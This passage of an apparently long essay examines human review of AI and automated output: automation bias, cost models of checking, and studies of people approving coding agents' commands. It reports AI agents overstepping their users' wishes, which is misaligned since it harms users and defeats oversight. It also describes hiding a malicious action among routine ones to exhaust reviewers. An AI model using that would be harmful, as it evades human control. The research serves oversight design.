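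If the low-prevalence effect does carry over, better tools will make it worse, because they leave fewer errors for people to find. Data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, suggest how large the problem could be. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 rarest kinds, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

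Suppose, for illustration, that the same rates applied to reviewers of 10,000 pieces of work. With a tool that let through 200 errors, they would catch 92% and miss 16. With a tool that let through 10, they would catch 27% and miss about 7. Reducing the tool's errors to a twentieth would therefore only roughly halve the number that remain after review.

The game's percentages refer to particular kinds of illegal item, not to illegal items in general, and this distinction may matter for reviewers too. Correcting badly named variables every day does not necessarily prepare someone to notice a mismatch between capital and small letters that turns up once a year. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise, because a colleague with similar experience to the people who wrote the tests may overlook the same things.

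## Automation complacency and automation bias

People miss errors when they are tired or when errors are rare, even if they work without a tool. A tool that is nearly always right can make them miss more. One reason is automation complacency, which means monitoring a reliable automated system too little and so missing its failures. Another is automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants.

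The shop's colleague could approve the faulty discount fix because of automation complacency, automation bias or the vigilance decrement. With the vigilance decrement, the colleague might skim past "VIP20" late in a long afternoon, even if the shop had no tests. A complacent colleague would never open the list of stored codes, because the tests passed and other work is waiting. A colleague with automation bias might notice the capitals but approve the change anyway, assuming that the tests covered them.

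Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate complacency from bias. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably but note that others trace the two to different causes. The distinction is useful for improving reviews because requiring everyone to open the list of stored codes would help the complacent colleague but not the biased one. Both definitions depend on how much checking a situation warrants, and some researchers argue that it is reasonable to check a very reliable system only rarely.

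### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool didn't detect it, as when the shop's tests don't flag the faulty fix and the colleague approves it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction or warning from the tool, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The colleague would make this kind of error by having the developer rewrite a good change because an AI reviewer wrongly reported a security hole in it.

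A false pass mostly invites errors of omission, because a green tick doesn't draw attention to anything specific. The distinction between errors of omission and commission is less clear when a tool explains its verdict. An AI reviewer might pass the faulty fix and comment that customers can now type any code in capitals or small letters. A colleague who relies on that comment instead of trying "VIP20" misses the fault and also follows bad advice.

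### Monitoring alongside other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulator, forty people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

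The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed high or low throughout, and for others it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability. Since some of the constant routines had low reliability, the steadiness of a tool's performance seems to matter as well as its quality.

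When monitoring was their only task, participants in the simulator detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. They did badly only when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. This is the clearest difference from the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's participants got worse even though they had nothing to do except watch the clock.

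In an earlier review cited by Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with a single task. They linked it more closely to mental load than to juggling several tasks, and concluded that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is harder to verify. Giving each change undivided attention may therefore not be enough to protect reviewers. A glance at a gauge may be enough to verify something in a simulator, but code and proofs can be very hard to check even for a reviewer with nothing else to do.

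### What an aid adds and takes away

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

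The 80 participants, all students, each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

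| What the aid did | Number of events | Average handled correctly, with the aid | Average handled correctly, without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aid also gave wrong instructions for six events. Students followed these instructions 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the screen, and only one student never followed any of them. The total for students without the aid implies that they handled almost all of those six events correctly.

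The aid was still worth having, because it helped with the 88 ordinary events more than it hurt with the other 12. But reviewers are there to catch what the tool misses, and the aid cut the students' catch rate on unannounced events from 97% to 59%. Because the tool changes how people check, measuring how well reviewers do without it can overstate how well they will do with it, even if people and the tool have no tendency to miss the same errors.

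The students underrated the aid they were relying on, so an exaggerated opinion of it does not explain their errors. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but the students on average put both figures at about 82%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). Those who thought that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

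### An explanation based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on automation complacency and automation bias and proposes a single model of both, in which attention plays the central role. How much attention people give an automated system depends on their own readiness to rely on machines, on features of the system such as its reliability and consistency, and on the situation, especially how much other work they have. When these factors favour reliance, people withdraw attention from the information they would need to check the system. They may stop looking at the information, or they may look at it without taking it in.

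People who check an automated system less know less about what is happening, but this usually does no harm because the system is right. Each time nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to think that less checking was enough, so they check even less. This can continue until the system fails and they miss a problem it didn't flag or follow its bad advice. People who discover the failure tend to trust the system less and monitor it more closely.

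That correction works only if people find out about the failure. A false pass that nobody notices looks like a true one, so it strengthens the reviewer's confidence when it should weaken it. The shop would probably hear about "VIP20" from angry customers within a day. An error in a seldom-used part of a program, or in a research result that nobody tries to repeat, might go unnoticed for years, and during that time the reviewer would have good reason to trust the approvals.

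The model fits the better performance of people whose routine alternated between good and bad, since every bad spell could interrupt the cycle. It fits less well for people whose routine was always poor, who were in the group that did worse even though they had plenty of failures to learn from.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in experts, novices and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Experience with one tool may therefore protect a reviewer less than an employer would hope.

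Inattention does not explain every omission, though. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people are too quick to blame complacency when someone using an alerting tool misses a problem. They think the cause is often how people make decisions under uncertainty, which depends on the case and the person's skill as well as the tool's design. Suppose the shop's colleague sees the capitals in "VIP20", is unsure whether they matter, and takes the green tick as some evidence that they don't. The colleague has made an error of omission without neglecting anything. In signal detection terms, the tick has made the colleague's criterion for reporting a problem stricter.

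### Teachers and doctors as reviewers of AI

People in the simulator experiments responded to events as they happened, but more recent experiments use tasks closer to signing off on finished work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked teachers to review a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that an AI system had given it and others that a human colleague had.

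*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a sample of student work in their own subject, a checklist showing which parts of the answer were right, and a grade of five out of ten. Some saw work that deserved an eight, so the grade was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved a two, so it was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

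When the grade was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger for teachers who thought an AI had given it. If teachers correcting a colleague ended up one point too low on average, those correcting the AI would have ended up 1.22 points too low. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference. This comparison measures only the effect of the label. Any grade already on the page may also influence teachers, whoever gave it, so the wrong grade's total effect could be larger.

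Teachers who saw the harsh grade tended to credit the AI with more ability and responsibility, and this accounted for over half of the effect. They seem to have taken strictness as a sign of competence. Yet according to Dolan, teachers considered human colleagues fairer, more competent and more accountable than AI, and most didn't want to grade with it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology.

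A false pass is more like the lenient grade than the harsh one, because it too gives faulty work more credit than it deserves. On that reading, the study is mildly reassuring about people who review AI-checked work. But the checklist made the correct grade easy to work out, and the teachers reviewed only one grade, so they had not first seen a long run of correct ones. People might also defer more when a tool they know to be strict, such as a proof checker, passes something, which the experiment did not test.

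In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). That is below the rough line of one half for independent judgment, but it does not by itself measure automation bias, since physicians might miss just as many errors in a colleague's draft.

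The physicians did about equally well whether a draft contained an objective error or left something out. But when Fox and colleagues tested AI models as checkers of medical notes, the models were much better at detecting added or altered information than missing facts. The models scored pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error. Across eight versions of the check, they ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, and only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would achieve 50%.

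If this pattern holds more widely, missing information will account for a large share of AI checkers' false passes, and people may be more useful there than their modest catch rate suggests. Fox and colleagues treat their comparison with the physicians as only indicative because the tasks and materials differed.

### Explanations, training and accountability

Explanations meant to help people see when an AI's reasoning is bad often make the system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Romeo and Conti found this in a review of 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Very technical explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

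People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that encourage people to check for themselves. For the discount fix, an AI reviewer might list the kinds of stored code that the tests didn't cover, instead of arguing that the fix is correct. Romeo and Conti's review covers only journal articles, and computer scientists publish much of their work in conference papers, so it may have missed relevant experiments.

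The evidence on training is mixed. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another learned that they had to. A third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

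Only the lesson about the two kinds of error helped. Students who had it followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 64% of those who had learned only that they could check. Telling students that they must check made no reliable difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or adding a co-pilot. The co-pilots were not entirely free to help, however, because the researchers had also given them 75 multiplication problems.

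None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which are mostly what a false pass leads to. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to remember their training, whereas when the aid gives no signal, they have to decide for themselves when to check.

Doctors with much longer training were still vulnerable to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group.

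According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, that group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, and only three of the six cases contained errors. If the entire difference came from those three, the physicians' scores on them were about 23 points lower. Erroneous suggestions lowered physicians' scores even after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

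*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warning people about an AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its biases. Together with Skitka's result on wrong instructions, this suggests that Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training does not prevent automation bias, but that training can reduce some forms of the bias.

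Holding people accountable has a similarly uneven record. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so it doesn't show that a manager could reduce errors by making people feel that way.

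The pilots' own accounts of their decisions were also unreliable. They tended to remember seeing evidence that they would have expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely says the list of stored codes looked fine may be making the same mistake.

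## When checking less is a reasonable response

Calling a reviewer complacent assumes that they should have checked more. Researchers have mostly inferred this from the failures people missed. Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Suppose each fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and a person with other instruments to watch does best overall by looking at that gauge every 20 seconds. That person will miss about half the faults without doing anything wrong. On their account, people are complacent only if they look at the relevant information less often than an optimal observer would.

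By this standard, someone who hardly looks is complacent even if nothing fails, and someone who misses a failure may not be at fault. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's further point that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system design. If the shop expects its colleague to approve forty changes in an afternoon, it has largely decided how closely the colleague will read the discount fix.

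### Measuring people against an optimal observer

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out what an optimal observer would do in the flight simulator from the first complacency experiments. They had already repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people, using a camera to track where each person looked. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. A constantly good automated routine missed 2 of them, a constantly poor one missed 7, and a third kind alternated between the two levels. People with the constantly good routine caught the smallest share of the malfunctions it missed and looked at the gauges least.

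To find out whether participants looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that people can look at only one thing at a time, for at least a second, so the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display share at most 60 looks a minute. They gave each task a penalty that runs from 1 for someone who never looks to 0 for someone who looks constantly. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of the routine's failures that the person misses. They estimated how quickly each penalty falls with more frequent looks by having a few people look at one display in time with a metronome, then calculated the division of attention that minimizes the sum of the three penalties.

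The best strategy was to look at the steering about every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same for the good routine as for the poor one, because failures came without warning and catching a given share of them took the same rate of looking whether there were two or seven. But each look was much less likely to find a failure with the good routine. At the optimal rate, a person with the good routine looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes to find two failures.

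This result does not justify watching a reliable system less, but it depends on counting the share of failures missed. If each missed failure did equal damage, missing all seven would be three and a half times as bad as missing both of the two, and it would make sense to check a reliable routine less often. The participants had no reason to weigh failures this way, because the researchers had told them that the three tasks were equally important.

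People with the constantly good routine looked at the gauges less often than was optimal. But after the first half hour they began to improve, and by the eighth block they looked about as often as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the group's poor performance, since complacency should grow with experience of a reliable system. That seems too generous, because the participants had monitored less than they should have for over an hour. The evidence for improvement is also thin, since there were only six people in each condition and the general trend towards better strategies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09).

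Even after the group began looking as often as the others, it caught a smaller share of the failures. The camera recorded where people looked, but not what they took in. Time spent with a file open would be an equally doubtful measure of code review.

### What it costs to catch an error

In the simulator, a person who looks at one display gives up only the chance to look at another, but a review in an office costs money, and a manager can ask whether it is worth paying for.

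Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work is wrong even though the tool passed it, *c* the reviewer's conditional catch rate, *L* the loss if wrong work goes into use, and *k* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the team pays *k* and still loses *L* whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected total is *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. The second figure is lower when

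*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

A review is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a false pass, multiplied by the conditional catch rate and the loss, exceeds the cost of reviewing. For simplicity, this comparison leaves out the cost of fixing the errors the reviewer catches and of rejecting correct work.

Suppose each review costs $50. Reviewing all 9,810 results that passed the tool, 10 of them wrong, costs $490,500. Vera catches 5 of the 10 false passes, at about $98,000 each. Tom catches half of one on average, at $981,000 per catch. Without the tool, Vera would review all 10,000 results for $500,000 and, again catching half of the errors, find 100 of the 200, at $5,000 each. Each error she catches therefore costs about twenty times as much when the tool has checked the results first.

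For most of what an online shop does, $98,000 is far too much to spend on catching one false pass. Customers would complain about "VIP20" within a day, and the shop would lose some sales and some goodwill. A colleague who glances at the green ticks and moves on may be using the afternoon well. For software that moves customers' money, one wrong change could easily cost more than $98,000, so only glancing at the ticks would be negligent. The $98,000 is also an average, and the cost per catch can vary within a batch. If 4 of the 10 false passes were among the 981 changes that affect payments, Vera could read only those changes, catch 2 false passes, and spend about $24,500 on each.

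In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people come to trust machines, Lee and See (2004) say designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Appropriate, or calibrated, reliance means relying on a tool as much as its actual reliability justifies. Under the inspection rule, reliability alone doesn't determine how much checking is enough. Two teams with the same test suite and the same error rate should rely on the suite differently if one sells T-shirts and the other runs a bank.

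A reviewer who skips the reading for good reasons still hasn't judged the work. Other people therefore learn equally little from Tom's approvals whether he has worked out that reading isn't worthwhile or is just lazy.

### How long to keep reading

The inspection rule covers only whether a person reviews, but reviewers also decide when to stop. Lijo (2026) models this second choice in *Counting the Bandages* for someone checking an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. Repairing the error takes *R* minutes if the reviewer finds it, and a missed error uses up *L* minutes later.

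In the first minute of reading, a reviewer has a probability of roughly 1/κ of finding an existing error, and finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes. That minute is worth spending only if the error rate is above κ/(*L* − *R*). Lijo takes κ as 5 minutes, *R* as 10 and *L* as 600, so the threshold is 0.85%. If the error rate is higher, the reviewer should keep reading until the chance that the draft contains an error they haven't found has fallen to 0.85%.

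| Share of drafts with an error | Best reading time | Share with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

Between the first two rows, the AI's error rate falls to a tenth, but just as many errors get through because the reviewer reasonably chooses to save time by checking less. The low-prevalence effect also makes better tools less beneficial than they seem, but in that case people mistakenly miss errors they are trying to find. The result in the table is exact only for this search formula. With other formulas, the share of errors that get through changes somewhat as the AI improves, and nobody has tested the prediction on people.

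In this model, trusting the AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. Reviewers who think errors are ten times rarer than they are save about 12 minutes of work on each draft. But if the true error rate is well above the threshold, they end up 33.5 minutes worse off than a reviewer who knows that rate, once Lijo counts the damage from the extra errors. Reviewers who think errors are ten times more common than they are lose only about 7 minutes.

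A team also has to check a lot of work before it can justify not checking. Lijo uses a standard statistical result: to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold, a team must audit about (3 ÷ threshold) pieces of work and find no errors. For a threshold of 0.85%, that means 352 clean drafts. If a false pass would cost the team in the earlier example $98,000, Vera's reviews stop being worthwhile when fewer than about 1 in 981 results is wrong. Showing that the tool is that accurate would take over 2,900 clean audits.

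Those audits would also have to find every error. Vera misses half the errors, so she would need about 5,900 clean reviews to establish the same thing, and Tom would need almost 59,000. A long run of clean approvals can therefore be very weak evidence that the work is reliable if the reviewer seldom notices errors.

### When someone else bears the loss

The inspection rule compares the total cost of reviewing with the total loss from errors, but the same person rarely bears both. As Lijo remarks, the person who pays for an error that gets through is "often someone else". If a false pass would cost $1 million, a $50 review by Vera prevents an expected loss of about $510. But if her company would bear only 5% of the loss and its customers the rest, the review saves the company about $25, which is less than the review costs. The company could then reasonably skip it, even though its customers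 would be worse off.

The same gap can exist between reviewers and their employer. A reviewer who spends an hour on a colleague's pull request falls an hour behind on their own work, while the employer gets most of the benefit. Giving reviewers time for reviews changes that trade-off in a way that telling them to be more vigilant doesn't. This fits Moray and Inagaki's view that the fault may lie in the design of the system.

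Who bears the loss also affects how we should interpret experiments, because participants usually have little to lose. Lijo discusses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI was worth using only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have correctly judged that little depended on their answers. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations, and that an experiment could separate them by varying the stakes or by telling people how often the AI was wrong. Any study that infers automation bias from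 people who had nothing at stake has a similar problem.

### An error rate that nobody has measured

To apply the inspection rule, a reviewer needs to know *p*, the share of passed work that is wrong, but in practice they know only about the errors that someone noticed. If nobody else reports any, Vera will find 5 errors in 9,810 results and estimate the rate at about 1 in 2,000, half the true figure. Tom will find at most one, and his estimate will average a twentieth of the true figure.

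The error then feeds back into the decision. With $1 million at stake, suppose Tom believes that he would catch half of any false passes if he read carefully. He calculates from his own estimate of the error rate that a careful $50 review would save about $25, so he stops reading. At the true error rate, it would save $510. Once he stops, he finds no errors, and his estimate falls to zero. The tool could get much worse, say after an update to the agent that writes the code, and Tom would have no way of noticing. This is the strongest objection to the defence of checking less, because a reviewer who follows the rule faithfully can move further and further from the right answer.

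Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate on AI reviewers, with no human participants. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies, and could look up the correct values one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The experimenter had planted errors in 30% of the briefs.

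When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let a wrong figure through in 9 of 40 briefs. By the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. If the rate had really been 3%, however, checking nothing would have lost an expected 18 minutes per brief, while checking all nine lines would have taken 27. All the harm came from skipped lookups, because the model corrected the wrong figure whenever a lookup exposed it.

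In another 40 reviews, Lijo also told the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing. One model's response to prices in a prompt is poor evidence of how people behave, but it shows that a reviewer can follow the inspection rule and still do badly if the error rate it relies on is wrong.

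### Very large losses and limited attention

Some errors in AI safety research could do far more than $1 million of damage. Suppose a company relies on a safety evaluation to decide whether to release a model, and a false pass would cost $10 billion. If 1 in 981 such passes is wrong, a review that catches half of the false passes is worth about $5 million. The company could justify skipping a $50 review of that quality only by showing that fewer than one pass in 100 million is wrong, which would take about 300 million clean audits. In a case like this, the rule does not support checking less and would justify spending far more than $50 on a review.

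Nobody knows the loss, however. Someone who expects later checks to catch the error might put it at $10,000, and then the same review is worth about $5. But even a small chance of disaster can make the review worth far more. If there is a 1% chance that the loss is $10 billion and it is otherwise $10,000, the average loss is about $100 million and the review is worth about $51,000. Much of the work in a safety project carries no such risk. A script that sets the colours on a chart, for example, can be wrong without leading anyone to release a dangerous model.

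With losses this large, even Tom's reviews seem worth having, since catching 5% of false passes would be worth about $500,000 each time. But having people sign off on everything could backfire, as Turan (2026) explains in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan considers a guard program that scores the risk of each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting files, and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. The paper simulates this reviewer, who judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

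Turan ran 125 deliberately difficult actions past this simulated reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that went ahead.

| Reviews before reliability falls | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that went ahead at that setting | Dangerous actions that went ahead when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
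| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In a simulation with 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard sent 88% of those actions to the reviewer, and never succeeded when the guard sent 26%.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed decline in reliability and are not findings about real people. Also, only one person labelled which actions were dangerous, and three AI personas that labelled the same actions agreed with one another only moderately. Research on vigilance makes some decline in reliability plausible but gives no reason to expect the particular decline assumed here.

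If real reviewers tire in roughly this way, the inspection rule leaves out a drawback of each review. Reading a trivial change costs $50 and also makes Vera a little less likely to catch the next false pass. Turan knows of no study that has measured how quickly people tire when they review agents' actions, so a team has to guess at a sensible limit.

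## How developers approve AI-written code and agents' commands

Turan had to guess how quickly people become less reliable as they review one agent action after another. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment that gives a rough answer for one kind of review. People stopped far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

One likely reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt or request after seeing it many times. A developer who has clicked "allow" on forty harmless requests may click it on the forty-first without reading. This can happen even when the developer isn't tired and doesn't overrate the tool. However, habituation is hard to distinguish from a sensible adjustment, because forty harmless requests are also some evidence that the next one will be harmless.

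Developers approve agents' work at two stages. While an agent is working, it may show a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. After it finishes, someone reviews the pull request.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can either ask the user before it runs a command or work in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides what to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

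The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

Habituation would produce a fall like this, but there are other possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts before it appeared, part of the gap reflects existing differences between testers rather than the effect of answering prompts. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had also been working longer and had learned that dangerous commands were rare.

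Repetition within a session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit from other work, or assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. That would have been a fair assumption, since none of their own files were at risk, and developers protecting their own work might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

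Anthropic published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. The experiment is stronger evidence because every tester faced a fault that the researchers had planted.

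### Commands that the classifier missed

The 13.6% catch rate covers all the dangerous commands. Anthropic's figures also give the conditional catch rate, which here is the share of the classifier's misses that people stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

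The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. Tom, the hypothetical reviewer who catches 5% of false passes, is therefore plausible. Having one of these testers review the commands the classifier passed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. They stopped fewer, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed also tended to look harmless to people. Because the numbers are small, the true rate at which people stop commands the classifier missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the study used, and the uncertainty is greater if there were only a few.

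The testers also did not know the classifier's verdicts. Skitka's students missed many more events when they flew with an aid than without one, so people who knew a classifier had already allowed a command might catch even less than 5%.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but Claude Code users overall reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, their 13.6% refusal rate shows that they were paying some attention to what the commands did. A refusal rate of 5% after 50 prompts would be barely higher than 3%, so an approval would be almost no evidence that the command was harmless.

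None of this shows how well a careful person would do. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. The post described switching to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Why people say yes to prompts

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click reflexively, but most commands are routine and deserve approval. Anthropic's better evidence is the contrast with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent.

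But plans and prompts differ in more than frequency. A plan is written in ordinary language, and a user may reject a sound one because they would prefer something else, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. The contrast shows that users engage with some requests much more than others, but it doesn't show that they would refuse 39% of commands if they read them all.

Many users let agents run commands without approving each one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

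Users may sometimes approve actions less out of habit than because the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions go ahead without individual approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in setup.py, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it whether to refuse.

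People also approve actions because they seem helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget, went beyond the agent's assigned tasks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the overreach. Long repetition and rarity explain little here, because five actions ran automatically, leaving at most 13 prompts to answer, and overreach was common. Participants more likely had trouble telling helpful actions from unauthorised ones, which is low sensitivity in signal detection terms, and fewer prompts would not fix that.

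Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee pointed out that an agent isn't much faster if it needs a click every ten seconds.

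More than three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and they should have caught far more if they had behaved as these respondents describe themselves. The testers were different people, and the respondents had more at stake in their own work, but a gap this wide is a reason not to treat the survey answers as a measure of what people do.

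### Reviewers who see more and more agent pull requests

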